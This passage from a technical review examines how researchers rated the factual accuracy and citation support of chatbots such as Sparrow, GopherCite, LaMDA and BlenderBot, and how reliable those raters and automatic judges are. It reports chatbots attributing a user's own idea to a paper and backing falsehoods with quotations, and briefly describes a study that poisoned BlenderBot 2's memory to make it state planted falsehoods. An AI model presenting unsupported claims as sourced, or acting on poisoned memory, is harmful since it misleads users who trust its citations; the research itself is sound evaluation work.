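In 51% of the missed cases, raters changed their minds after reading Sparrow's reply and agreed that evidence wouldn't be useful. They had answered the first question before seeing any reply, so they had to guess what kind Sparrow would give. A question may seem to need a source until the chatbot answers it with a refusal or a general remark.

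Glaese and colleagues found three common explanations for the other half. Sometimes the user had asked for something like medical advice and Sparrow had correctly declined. Sometimes the raters made a mistake. Sometimes all the search results were poor, so reranking picked a reply without evidence.

When its search results were poor, Sparrow could have shown fragments that raters would probably have rejected. It showed nothing instead, which kept those cases out of the denominator of the 78% figure. This may well be the right behavior, since an irrelevant fragment doesn't help anyone, but the user still gets a factual reply with no source. When someone asked whether guns work when wet, Sparrow found no relevant results and said, without showing evidence, that many modern guns are safe to use in wet weather.

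If we accept the raters' revised judgments and exclude half of the 42 turns without evidence, Sparrow's overall share rises from 66% to about 71%. That is probably the highest reasonable figure. Excluding those turns also favors vague chatbots, because a reply that claims little needs no evidence.

### Why the score fell to 54%

Glaese and colleagues also tested Sparrow with GopherCite's screen, procedure and questions. They used 121 requests for explanations and required Sparrow to search every time.

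| System | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| GopherCite, best of 16 answers | 59% ± 7.4 |
| Sparrow, always searching, best of 4 | 54% ± 7.5 |

The two systems did about equally well, which is a good result for Sparrow because its model is a quarter the size of GopherCite's. But 54% is 24 points below Sparrow's score in conversation, a gap more than four times its standard error.

Part of the explanation must be that Sparrow could no longer choose a reply without evidence. In conversation, it generated four candidate replies with evidence and four without. In this test, it had only the four with evidence and had to show one of them, however poor the search results were. The 54% is therefore a share of all the questions, and in that respect it is best compared with the 66%.

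The questions were also harder to answer from a single fragment. About half of the opening messages in the conversation test came from people asking factual questions, many of which would have had short answers. Here every question required an explanation, which often involves several claims. GopherCite also scored lower on explanations (67%) than on factual questions (80%).

GopherCite's instructions to raters may also have been stricter. Its raters could approve a quotation only if it supported the whole answer and they needed nothing more. Several raters judged each answer, and a tied vote counted against it. According to the published wording of their question, Sparrow's raters only had to say whether the evidence convinced them that the answer was correct. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how many of the 24 points each one explains.

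Scores can differ by several points even when raters use the same form. GopherCite scored 67% on these explanations in its own paper and 59% when Sparrow's researchers had it rated again. That difference is within the margin of error but larger than the gap between GopherCite and Sparrow.

When raters compared Sparrow's answers directly with GopherCite's, they preferred Sparrow's 63% of the time (90% interval 56% to 70%), even though they had found them no better supported and perhaps slightly worse. DeepMind's reward models had mainly learned to predict preference.

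## Are replies with evidence more often true?

A reply can be false even if a rater finds its excerpt convincing. Glaese and colleagues therefore ran a smaller study in which some of the researchers fact-checked Sparrow's replies. They judged 82% of its factual replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% for a chatbot that never searches. But Sparrow had also had far more training than the other chatbot, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from evidence.

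### Two hundred conversations checked for truth

Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the baseline, Chinchilla with written instructions and no further training. The researchers told them to ask factual questions and follow-ups, and didn't ask them to make the chatbot misbehave.

The researchers then gave each reply up to two ratings. First, they rated its claims as false, mostly false, unsure, mostly true or true, using general knowledge and outside sources and ignoring any evidence on the screen. Second, if Sparrow had shown evidence, they judged whether it was enough to verify the reply. They set aside small talk and questions about Sparrow itself, and left "unsure" replies out of the percentages.

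| Chatbot | True or mostly true | True |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with instructions, never searching | 63% ± 4.5 | 44% ± 4.6 |
| Sparrow | 82% ± 3.2 | 63% ± 4.0 |

Sparrow's lead is 19 points in both columns. Even so, 37% of its factual replies fell short of fully true.

The paper doesn't give the number of rated replies. If the margins are 90% intervals, as the paper describes them, they imply about 310 replies for the baseline and 390 for Sparrow. If they are single standard errors, like those in the table of support scores, they imply about 115 and 145. Even with the smaller samples, the 19-point gain is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

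On either reading, the count includes about a quarter more replies from Sparrow than from the baseline. If the conversations were about equally long, Sparrow gave more factual replies than the baseline but about 40% fewer false ones.

### Researchers checking their own chatbot

The fact-checkers belonged to the team that built Sparrow, and they could tell which chatbot they were rating because only Sparrow displayed excerpts. DeepMind released the transcripts with a warning that the ratings are cursory and unreliable, and some do look wrong. In one conversation, Sparrow claimed that the house sparrow used to belong to the genus *Passer* but now has a separate genus. The researchers rated the reply true, although the house sparrow (*Passer domesticus*) is still in *Passer*.

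Leaving out the "unsure" replies can also hide serious faults. One user had synesthesia, a condition in which, for example, people see colors when they hear sounds. The user wondered whether synapses have a different storage capacity in people with the condition. Sparrow replied that, according to a research paper, they do. The excerpt beside the reply doesn't mention synapses. Sparrow had attributed the user's own suggestion to a paper, but the researchers couldn't say whether the claim was true, so the reply didn't count against Sparrow.

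The researchers also did not judge whether a reply was useful. They rated as true Sparrow's reply to a user who asked what dishes to make with edamame. Sparrow said that it didn't know any recipes and ended with "There are some recipes here:", leaving the user to read the excerpt.

The questions suited Sparrow because they covered subjects with plenty of decent web pages, such as cheese, greyhounds and the Earth's circumference. Glaese and colleagues stress that anyone who looks for questions Sparrow gets wrong will easily find them.

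The Sparrow paper reports only "some evidence" that search results, together with training for good evidence, make Sparrow's answers more correct. But Sparrow had also learned from people's preferences, and it chose each reply from eight candidates. Both could have reduced false statements without any search. To isolate the effect of search, the study would have needed a third set of conversations in which the fully trained Sparrow had its search switched off.

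### The same model with and without sources

Another test in the Sparrow paper compares the trained model's accuracy with and without evidence, though on quiz questions instead of conversations. The researchers asked the model questions from three collections and checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply. On TriviaQA, the largest collection, evidence raised accuracy in every gender, country and occupation category they examined.

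This test gives better evidence that search itself helps than the conversations do. But it can't establish that a whole reply is true, since a reply may name the right person and get the birth year wrong. Searching for a quiz question may also turn up the same question with its answer attached. Glaese and colleagues worried about this with another test, a collection of exam questions, and ran it without search.

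Evidence didn't help equally with every subject. On one collection of questions, the model's accuracy was related to the gender and occupation of the people in the questions only when it had evidence. On TriviaQA, accuracy was related to country, but this relationship disappeared when the model had evidence.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract falsehoods, Menick and colleagues report that GopherCite, which uses retrieval, scored 22.4% on truthfulness, compared with 31.0% for Gopher. The two systems scored about the same when an answer had to be both truthful and informative.

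| System | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no quotations | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

The drop occurred because GopherCite gave almost no answers that were truthful but told the user nothing. Subtracting the last column from the first shows that about 10% of Gopher's answers were of this kind. DeepMind had trained GopherCite always to answer directly, so it replaced these harmless evasions with false statements and quotations to back them. (InstructGPT benefited from the same kind of evasion in the news test against BlenderBot 3.) The training to answer directly may have caused more of the drop than the web pages did, because the two systems differed in both.

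Retrieved text can also directly cause false replies. BlenderBot 2 retrieves notes from its long-term memory as well as pages from the web. In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), Atkins, Zhao and colleagues planted falsehoods in that memory by attaching them to personal remarks, such as the speaker's favorite ice cream flavor. When they later asked about the subject, the chatbot was 328% more likely to state the falsehood as fact if its memory contained it.

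### Truth and evidence in seven conversations

The published percentages don't show how often Sparrow gave good evidence for a false reply, but the transcripts include ratings for both evidence and truth. The table shows the counts of these ratings for the first seven Sparrow conversations on DeepMind's page.

| Researchers' verdict on the reply | Evidence supportive or mostly supportive | Evidence weaker or unclear | No evidence shown |
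|---|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 41 | 6 | 0 |
| Mostly false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If we leave out the last two rows, as the paper does, 42 replies had supportive evidence and only one of those was mostly false. But these seven conversations went unusually well. The crowdworkers rated all of them "very good", and 47 of the 48 replies outside those two rows (98%) were true or mostly true, compared with 82% in the full study. False replies with supportive evidence are probably more common in the other conversations.

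The one exception was in the conversation about synesthesia. The user asked whether the condition is linked to IQ, and Sparrow answered that, according to a research paper, it isn't. But the excerpt describes a study in which people trained to experience something like synesthesia may also have gained IQ points. If anything, this suggests a link, so it's hard to see why the researchers rated the excerpt as supportive.

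Another of the 42 looks wrong even though the researchers passed it. Sparrow explained "non-polar" as meaning that a molecule has no electric charge. But water molecules have no overall charge either, and water is polar. Polarity depends on how evenly the charge is spread. The excerpt begins mid-word, with "ctric charge around atoms", so the program that cut it out may have removed the phrase needed for a correct explanation.

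In both replies, then, the excerpt didn't really support the claim, and researchers with time to check approved it anyway.

In this small sample, true replies with weak evidence were more common than false ones with approved evidence. For example, a user asked why the distance around the equator is greater than around the poles. Sparrow correctly said that the Earth bulges at the equator, but the excerpt gave only the polar distance and some history of how people measured it.

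### When the source really does back a falsehood

The clearest cases come from GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn such houses. Raters found the answer plausible and supported, as they did with the Red Bull slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that their training data didn't cover such cases, so their checks on the raters' work never revealed the problem.

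Raters did not accept every bad answer. Asked what the lines on your palm mean, GopherCite took its answer, "you are a heartless pig", from a humorous article, and raters judged it neither plausible nor supported. GopherCite did well when a published source had corrected a myth. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the ten percent figure.

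An excerpt from a serious page can still mislead if it omits a qualification. The Shakespeare count described earlier, for example, appeared without its sample size. In a milder case, a user asked GopherCite whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients. It answered "No" and added that microwaving might preserve them. The quotation is more careful, with "usually" in one sentence and "in some cases" in the next. Raters accepted the answer, which is roughly right, but a reader who skipped the quotation would come away too confident.

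A supported claim can also become false over time, as the one about Thierry Henry's job at Monaco did. But a reply can be outdated even when its source is current. When a user asked Sparrow what fraction of Afghanistan the Taliban controlled, it replied that this was unclear and that the Taliban remained a threat to the Afghan government. The Taliban had overthrown that government in August 2021, and the excerpt beside the reply refers to a "Taliban-governed Afghanistan". Sparrow apparently relied on what it had learned in training instead of the excerpt.

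Sparrow handled other changing facts well. When asked about American house prices, it gave a figure and its date, the first quarter of 2022, so anyone reading the reply a year later could see that it was old.

Some sources are mistaken. SeeKeR copied Wong Kar-wai's birth year from a website that gave a different year from Wikipedia, and a rater who saw only that website would have no reason to object. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved websites would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim people want to check.

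A source may also report its findings correctly while other sources disagree. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. A system that shows only one quotation cannot also show those failed replications. It can also present one side of a dispute, or the majority's opinion, as settled fact.

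Sparrow's reply about cheese has some of this weakness. A user asked whether it's a good idea to eat lots of cheese before bed. Sparrow said it is, citing an article on Livestrong, a health and lifestyle website, about a substance in cheese that helps people feel sleepy. The researchers rated the evidence supportive but weren't sure the claim was true. The article recommends a snack of cheese and crackers, or cottage cheese, rather than lots of cheese, and one lifestyle article isn't enough to settle a question about sleep.

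Both DeepMind papers discuss one remedy, debate, in which a second system looks for evidence against the claim. Glaese and colleagues call the early results mixed. They cite Saunders and colleagues, who found that model-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries, and Parrish and colleagues, who found that showing people explanations didn't make them more accurate.

### Convincing pages for bad advice

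Search also made it easier for Sparrow to defend things it shouldn't have said. DeepMind had given it rules against stereotypes and against medical, legal and financial advice, and paid people to try to make it break them. Training made Sparrow more resistant on most of the rules, but didn't help with stereotypes, insults, slights against particular groups, or medical and legal advice.

Glaese and colleagues offer several possible explanations. To protect the raters' well-being, they had collected less training data on these rules. Many of the people whose preferences trained Sparrow had never worked with the rules and may have picked replies that broke them. Sparrow also often found convincing search results for its statements on medical and financial topics, and even for stereotypes, partly because the researchers hadn't blocked web forums. These explanations are hypotheses, so we don't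 know how much of the problem search caused.

In one conversation that participants marked as breaking the rules, a user who had been slapped asked how to sue. Sparrow answered that the user could sue for battery and showed a supporting excerpt from FindLaw, a legal information site. But the law differs from place to place, and Sparrow didn't ask where the user lived. A rater who judged only whether the excerpt supported the reply would have had good reason to approve it.

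A better measure would account for source quality, which neither DeepMind paper does. GopherCite passed along documents from Google "no matter where they come from".

### Why DeepMind asked about support

In its announcement of Sparrow, DeepMind (2022) said it asked people to judge the plausibility and support of answers instead of their correctness, because checking correctness is "difficult even for experts". Glaese and colleagues also defend support as a conservative standard.

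The seven conversations are consistent with this, though the sample is small, with six true replies whose evidence was insufficient and one false reply whose evidence passed. On TruthfulQA, however, far more replies counted as supported than as true. Support is a strict test for everyday questions that good websites answer, but a lenient one when the easiest thing to quote is a slogan, a novel or a popular mistake.

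Glaese and colleagues also defend a stricter standard than the one they asked their raters to apply. Their definition requires common sense or a trustworthy source, and it is conservative mainly because the source must be trustworthy. But the rating form required raters to judge only whether the evidence was convincing. A careful rater could have used the page's title to judge the source, but didn't have to.

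DeepMind also argues that showing the evidence lets users decide for themselves whether to trust a reply. This is an advantage over a chatbot that shows no evidence. Menick and colleagues add that an exact quotation takes users less effort than a link to a whole page. But the evidence only helps users who read the excerpt and can judge its source.

After each conversation in the correctness study, the crowdworkers rated how trustworthy they found the chatbot. They called Sparrow, the more accurate chatbot, trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time and the baseline 54% of the time. With about 100 conversations with each chatbot, the gap is roughly twice its standard error. Because the crowdworkers rated whole conversations, we can't tell whether they trusted the true replies more than the false ones, or whether the mere presence of a source impressed them.

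The user with synesthesia is a discouraging example. The user had worried that the condition was a sign of lowered mental capacity, and responded to the mostly false reply about IQ with "I am relieved to hear that". Sparrow's message had included the excerpt that should have raised doubts about the reply. Its next message said that people with synesthesia may do better on intelligence tests, which contradicts the claim that there is no link. At the end, the user gave Sparrow the page's top rating for trustworthiness, "very good".

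## How reliable are the raters' judgements of support?

Raters can judge fairly consistently whether a source supports a reply, provided they have training, time and the source in front of them. In the best-documented study, pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 88 or 89% of chatbot replies, though experts were stricter than those raters. The people who judged the BlenderBots, LaMDA and Sparrow had looser instructions, and the papers on these chatbots don't give a comparable agreement figure for support.

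### What the rating forms leave out

Suppose a user asks when a town built its lighthouse and the chatbot replies, "In 1884, ten years before the harbor." To judge support, a rater has to work out from the question that 1884 refers to the lighthouse. The reply also claims that the harbor dates from 1894. The rater must then read the source and decide whether it gives sufficient grounds for both dates, since a page that mentions only the lighthouse can support only the first.

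The forms described in earlier sections each cover some of this work.

| Rating form | Context | Claims | Source | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's researchers, 2021 | Conversation on screen | One verdict per reply | The human wizard's passage and one retrieved document | Whether anything is false or muddled |
| BlenderBot chats | Rater takes part in the conversation | One set of labels per reply | None | Whether anything seems false |
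| LaMDA | Separate question on whether the conversation makes sense | Rater looks up each claim but gives one verdict | Whatever the rater finds | Whether the reply matches the consensus online |
| Sparrow | Conversation on screen | One verdict per reply | One fragment of up to 500 characters | Whether the evidence is convincing |

None of these forms records a verdict for each claim, so if a rater checks the claim about the lighthouse but forgets the one about the harbor, nobody can tell afterward. Only Sparrow's form has raters judge whether the displayed source is good enough, but a rater who already knows when the lighthouse was built is easily convinced that it is.

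### "According to this source"

Rashkin and colleagues designed a stricter procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if a typical listener would agree that "According to this source, [statement]." AIS doesn't cover whether the source is right, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

Many replies make no sense after "According to this source" until someone fills in the context. In the main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. "25 years old" answers the question, but "According to this source, 25 years old" makes no sense. The rater has to judge the full meaning of the reply in its conversation, which linguists call an explicature. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A source that gives his birth date as February 25, 1943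 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this, although it doesn't state his age and the rater has to do the subtraction.

Raters work in two stages. They first see only the conversation and the reply, and say whether they can understand everything in the reply. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it fully supports all of the information in the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source during the first stage. People are used to helping each other be understood in conversation, so a rater who can see the source may use it to make sense of an unclear reply without noticing.

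In the second stage, a reply fails if it changes even a slight detail, leaves out important context or words something misleadingly, but it doesn't have to answer the question. When a user asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, a model listed its leading bands. Raters passed the reply because the source named the same bands. Sparrow's raters would have had a reason to fail it, because their form also required a plausible, on-topic reply.

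In one borderline case, a user asked what awards Ann Veneman, a former head of UNICEF, had won. The model replied that Ann Veneman received the Award of Distinction from a college of the University of California, Davis, in 2009. Raters could understand this reply without a source. The source gave the same award and year but called the winner only "she" and "veneman". Two of the five raters accepted the reply, and the other three rejected it because the source never established that this was *Ann* Veneman.

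A strict rule about names can prevent mistakes, such as crediting someone with a relative's prize, though it may seem pedantic here because few people would doubt who the passage was about. Rashkin and colleagues had to set a policy on names in their instructions because raters couldn't settle the question by reading more carefully.

### How often trained raters agree

The raters were nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India. They began with a pilot in which they justified every rating in writing, and the researchers used the results to correct misunderstandings and revise the instructions. Rating a chatbot reply took more than six minutes on average in the pilot. Without the written justifications, it took a little over two minutes at first and 73 seconds by the end. Five raters judged each reply.

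Simple percentages can exaggerate how well raters agree. If nearly every reply is fine, two people who approve everything will agree nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that Rashkin and colleagues report, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

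| Judgement | Pairs of raters who agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Support, questions and answers (QReCC) | 89% | 0.76 |
| Support, Wizard of Wikipedia | 88% | 0.79 |
| Understandable, Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 |
| Support, QReCC, raters against experts | 78% | 0.54 |

(QReCC is a collection of conversations in which the user asks a series of questions.)

Raters agreed most often on whether Wizard of Wikipedia replies were understandable, but their alpha was lower there than on support. Nearly all of the replies were understandable, so two raters assigning the same mix of verdicts at random would disagree only about 18% of the time. The actual disagreement rate of 7% is therefore a smaller improvement on chance than it looks.

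Two of the paper's authors acted as experts, judging 50 QReCC examples separately and then discussing them until they agreed. The ordinary raters agreed with each other more than with the experts, and were usually more lenient. Many of the disputes were again about names. In one, the raters accepted a reply about a charity founded by John Mayer even though its source mainly calls him "mayer", and the experts rejected it. High agreement among raters therefore partly reflects shared habits, and applying the experts' stricter standard would lower the share of replies that pass.

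Raters could also agree with each other and still be wrong, but a control test is reassuring. When a model wrote its answers without access to the source document, raters judged only 22 to 25% of its understandable answers to be supported, compared with 87 or 88% when it had the document.

AIS fits poorly with ordinary chat. Rashkin and colleagues had raters apply it to human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, and only 15.6% passed, even though the researchers had tried to avoid small talk by choosing replies that followed a question. A typical failure combined a fact about Kentucky with the remark "my parents are from kentucky!", which an encyclopedia could not confirm. LaMDA's raters were told not to count such personal remarks as factual claims, which seems sensible for a chatbot but makes its scores harder to compare with AIS results.

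### Asking about one fault at a time

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents ABC-Eval, a method in which raters mark whether each reply shows a particular behavior, such as ignoring the user or contradicting something said earlier. One label is for replies that hallucinate or misstate encyclopedic or expert knowledge, and another is for replies that use such knowledge accurately.

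The researchers first had students handle four to nine labels at once, and agreement (alpha) was only 0.18. They then split the work into small tasks of one to four related labels. Among annotators with graduate-level education, the group they could compare across both rounds, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They also added three practice conversations for each task, with explanations of every mistake. Anyone who got three or more turns wrong in the last practice conversation for the task on facts could not do that task.

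Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online jobs, often failed this training, so the researchers used experienced annotators from a specialist company, SurgeHQ, at about $20 an hour. The task on facts paid $1.96 per conversation, the most of any ABC-Eval task. At $20 an hour, that gave raters about six minutes for some 15 replies, or 23 seconds each. Many replies in a casual chat contain nothing to check, but raters still had little time to look things up.

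The paper plots agreement for each label without printing the numbers. A follow-up, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), gives them for 1,634 replies that two people had rated. The two ratings for false facts matched 95.2% of the time, but this figure is high partly because false facts were rare. Each round of ratings marked about 122 replies as false, and a calculation from the published scores shows that only about 83 of these were the same replies. So about a third of the errors that one rater found were not marked by the other.

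If every mark was correct and the two raters missed errors independently, each would have caught about two thirds of the errors, and the real total would be about 180 instead of 122. The estimate would be lower if some marks were false alarms, and higher if some errors sounded right to everyone. These raters had passed a training course, so the BlenderBot crowdworkers, who were busy playing a character, may well have missed a larger share.

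Finch and colleagues tested four chatbots in 400 conversations with university students on any topic the students liked. BlenderBot 2 used factual knowledge accurately in about 20% of its replies and got facts wrong in less than 1%. The researchers ran it without internet search, because the standard software didn't include it and an alternative search server made the chatbot too slow. These results are therefore not evidence for the benefits of internet retrieval.

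The result shows how low the error rate can be without web retrieval when a chatbot mostly makes small talk. One of the other three chatbots, BART with FiD-RAG from the first experiment behind BlenderBot 2, did use retrieval. Its error rate appears only in a chart, but the rates of false facts differed significantly between every pair of chatbots at the 0.05 level, so the label was sensitive enough to detect real differences. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of retrieval, because the chatbots differed in many other ways.

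The study also compared the labels with the students' ratings of their conversations. Knowledge, whether correct or incorrect, predicted these ratings poorly overall, while errors of common sense predicted them much better. People enjoying a chat may not notice or care about a wrong date.

### What the chatbot papers disclose

Thoppilan and colleagues judged LaMDA's groundedness by the majority vote of three crowdworkers. Voting helps when raters make unrelated mistakes. If each one is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Voting doesn't correct a misconception that most people share, and it doesn't settle cases like Ann Veneman's, where the raters disagree about the standard itself. Of the ten possible panels of three drawn from the five raters in that case, three would accept the reply by majority.

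Meta had crowdworkers review BlenderBot 3 messages that members of the public had rated on its website. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The judgements were about whether a message was good, and people dislike messages for many reasons besides false facts, so we can't infer from these figures how reliably anyone spotted an error.

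The agreement coefficients that Glaese and colleagues published for Sparrow cover judgements of whether a reply broke one of DeepMind's rules about harm. Raters can decide whether a reply is insulting without checking a source, so these coefficients don't show how well raters agree about evidence. The researchers also note that raters often lack the knowledge to judge whether a reply is well grounded. For example, a passage about black holes may look convincing to someone who can't follow it.

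The control tests on GopherCite suggest that people doing a similar task can at least recognize an irrelevant quotation. Fragments that are on the right subject and support most but not all of a reply are harder to judge.

### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

A source can also change how people feel about a reply they never check. Crowdworkers trusted Sparrow more often than the baseline, but they had some reason to because Sparrow was also more accurate. More recent studies with far more participants separate the effect of the number of citations from the effect of their quality.

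Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let the public put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025 they collected more than 12,000 votes. To see what went with winning, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the differences between two answers into a probability that one of them wins. With a single feature, it works like this:

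Probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−coefficient × difference))

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer with a one-unit advantage in citations on the researchers' standardized scale has a 55% chance of winning against an otherwise equal answer. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, so the same advantage in length gives a 58% chance.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively.

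Miroyan and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. An answer with more links may also cover more ground or be better organized, and the votes don't show whether anyone opened a page. Still, if readers routinely followed the links, irrelevant citations would probably reduce an answer's votes.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a voting platform similar to Search Arena, but for questions about scientific literature. Its users clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims, and the number of citations mattered much less than in Search Arena. People who ask about scientific papers may be more used to checking references, or may recognize the papers.

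*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly reports that, for research questions, human judges preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer in total. They also penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. But a reader can spot these mismatches without opening any source, so this result doesn't show that the judges checked whether the sources supported the answers.

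The evidence is weaker for news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) confirms that people favored answers with more citations across the full set of conversations. But the effect was not statistically significant in conversations where both answers cited at least one news source. Extra links might matter less once both answers have respectable ones, or the smaller sample might have been too noisy. The news outlets' quality ratings had no significant effect on votes either.

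All of these people were choosing the answer they liked, whereas Sparrow's raters had to answer a direct question about the evidence. Being told to check probably makes people more careful. But Sparrow's training also relied on raters' choices of the best reply, and a preference for visible sources could have influenced those choices. The *Search Arena* result is a reason to keep judgements of preference separate from judgements of support.

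### Language models as judges

Human checking is slow, so researchers have long tried to automate it. Older tools include entailment models, which classify whether one text follows from another. Q², introduced by Honovich and colleagues in 2021, generates questions about the reply, answers them from the source and compares those answers with the reply's. If the reply dates the lighthouse to 1884 and the source gives 1894, the reply fails. Automatic judges of this period tended to reject supported replies that heavily reworded the source and accept unsupported ones that reused many of its words, much as Knowledge F1 does.

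Open conversations add another difficulty because the judge must first find a source. Finch, Paek and Choi tested a program that looked up Wikipedia pages for the names in a reply, selected ten sentences and passed them to a classifier. They also tested ChatGPT-3.5, giving it the conversation and a definition of the fault but no source.

| Judge of false facts | Accuracy | F1 on false replies | Replies marked false |
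|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia lookup and classifier | 82.2% | 15.9 | 223 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 90.3% | 41.0 | 146 |
| A second human rater | 95.2% | 67.8 | 122 |

F1 has the same formula as in Knowledge F1, but here it measures the overlap between the judge's marks and a human's. It is more informative than accuracy because a judge that never marked anything false would be useless, yet it would be correct about 92.5% of the time, more often than either machine.

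Later language models judge support better when they have the source. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human assessors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organizes the long-running TREC evaluations, trained and paid the assessors. They judged answers from 45 entries on 36 topics, rating whether each sentence had full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited.

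When people worked from scratch, their verdict matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is interpreted on the same 0-to-1 scale as alpha, is about 0.33 when calculated from the published totals. This is far below the AIS figures, although three options leave more room for disagreement than two. Many of the disagreements involved partial support. GPT-4o found full support where the human found none in only 5.9% of cases.

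On a separate set of topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose from 56% to 72%. The increase shouldn't count as evidence that the model is more reliable than the 56% agreement indicated, because people tend to go along with a suggested answer unless it is obviously wrong, and the topics were different.

GPT-4o also gave higher support ratings than people did. People working from scratch found no support in 35% of the pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. The track's scoring gives one point for full support and half a point for partial support. On that scale, the same citations average 53% with human judges and 64% with GPT-4o, so switching from human judges to GPT-4o could raise a chatbot's score by 11 points.

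The ranking of the entries was much more stable. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two judges order a list, was above 0.79, so the human and automatic scores put roughly nine out of ten pairs of entries in the same order. An automatic judge can thus be useful for choosing between two systems even if its percentages are too high.

The human assessors may not have been right when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues took 537 disagreements and had another person judge them without help. For the pairs that people had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The researchers conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to people. The evidence is suggestive, but it rests on one judge, who was also lenient and found full support in half the cases. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed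 with GPT-4o even more often, but this may only show that language models tend to make similar judgements.

GPT-4o made different kinds of errors. It sometimes treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as the same. It could overlook the end of a sentence and rate the whole sentence as supported. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the claim.

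People made mistakes mostly by reading carelessly. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Another found full support for a claim about Swift and Harry Styles in a passage that didn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in such cases people rely on what they remember about the topic, even though the assessors were told to judge only the passage. Asking raters whether evidence is "convincing" invites the same mistake.

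Errors by automatic judges also affect the *Search Arena* result, because a language model decided which citations were irrelevant. If it labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant and some irrelevant ones as supporting, the two coefficients would be closer together than they should be. People may therefore prefer supporting citations to irrelevant ones somewhat more than the coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273 suggest.

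## What do audits find when each citation is checked against its source?

In early 2023, the links in answers from four commercial search chatbots fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the links didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Neither problem would necessarily have lowered the scores that Google and DeepMind published for LaMDA and Sparrow, because their raters gave one verdict per reply. Under LaMDA's rules, a reply with three claims and one good link counts as cited. On a form like Sparrow's, a rater who finds one of the claims in the excerpt may pass the whole reply.

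### Four statements and five links

To find such faults, an auditor has to split the reply into statements and open the page behind each link. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two scores for this kind of check:

Citation recall = statements that their own links fully support ÷ all statements about the external world

Citation precision = links that support their statement ÷ all links

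Suppose a user asks about an old tram line and the chatbot replies with four sentences and five links.

| Statement | Links | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 1902. | 1, 2 | Page 1 gives the year. Page 2 is about buses. | Yes |
| It closed in 1951 after a flood and years of losses. | 3, 4 | Page 3 gives the year and the flood. Page 4 describes the losses. | Yes, by both together |
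| The depot is now a theater with 300 seats. | 5 | Page 5 mentions the theater but not its size. | No |
| At its peak, the line carried 4,000 people a day. | None | Page 1 happens to give this figure. | No |

The links fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Pages 3 and 4 together support the whole second sentence, though neither does alone, so both links count as good. Link 5 does not count as good because no other linked page supplies the missing number of seats. Link 1 is also good, so three of the five links are good and precision is 60%. The last sentence counts against recall even though page 1 contains the figure, because the sentence doesn't link to that page.

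Under LaMDA's measures, this reply would count as cited, and also as grounded if the raters' own searches confirmed all four sentences.

A chatbot can do well on recall and badly on precision, or the reverse. One that attached dozens of pages to every sentence would probably raise its recall but greatly lower its precision. A long answer with only one link, which fully supports its sentence, has a precision of 100% and a recall close to zero.

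### Four search engines and 1,450 questions

Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat the same 1,450 questions between late February and late March 2023. They describe these products as following the pattern of earlier systems such as LaMDA and Sparrow, which they didn't test. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither included links in its answers at the time.

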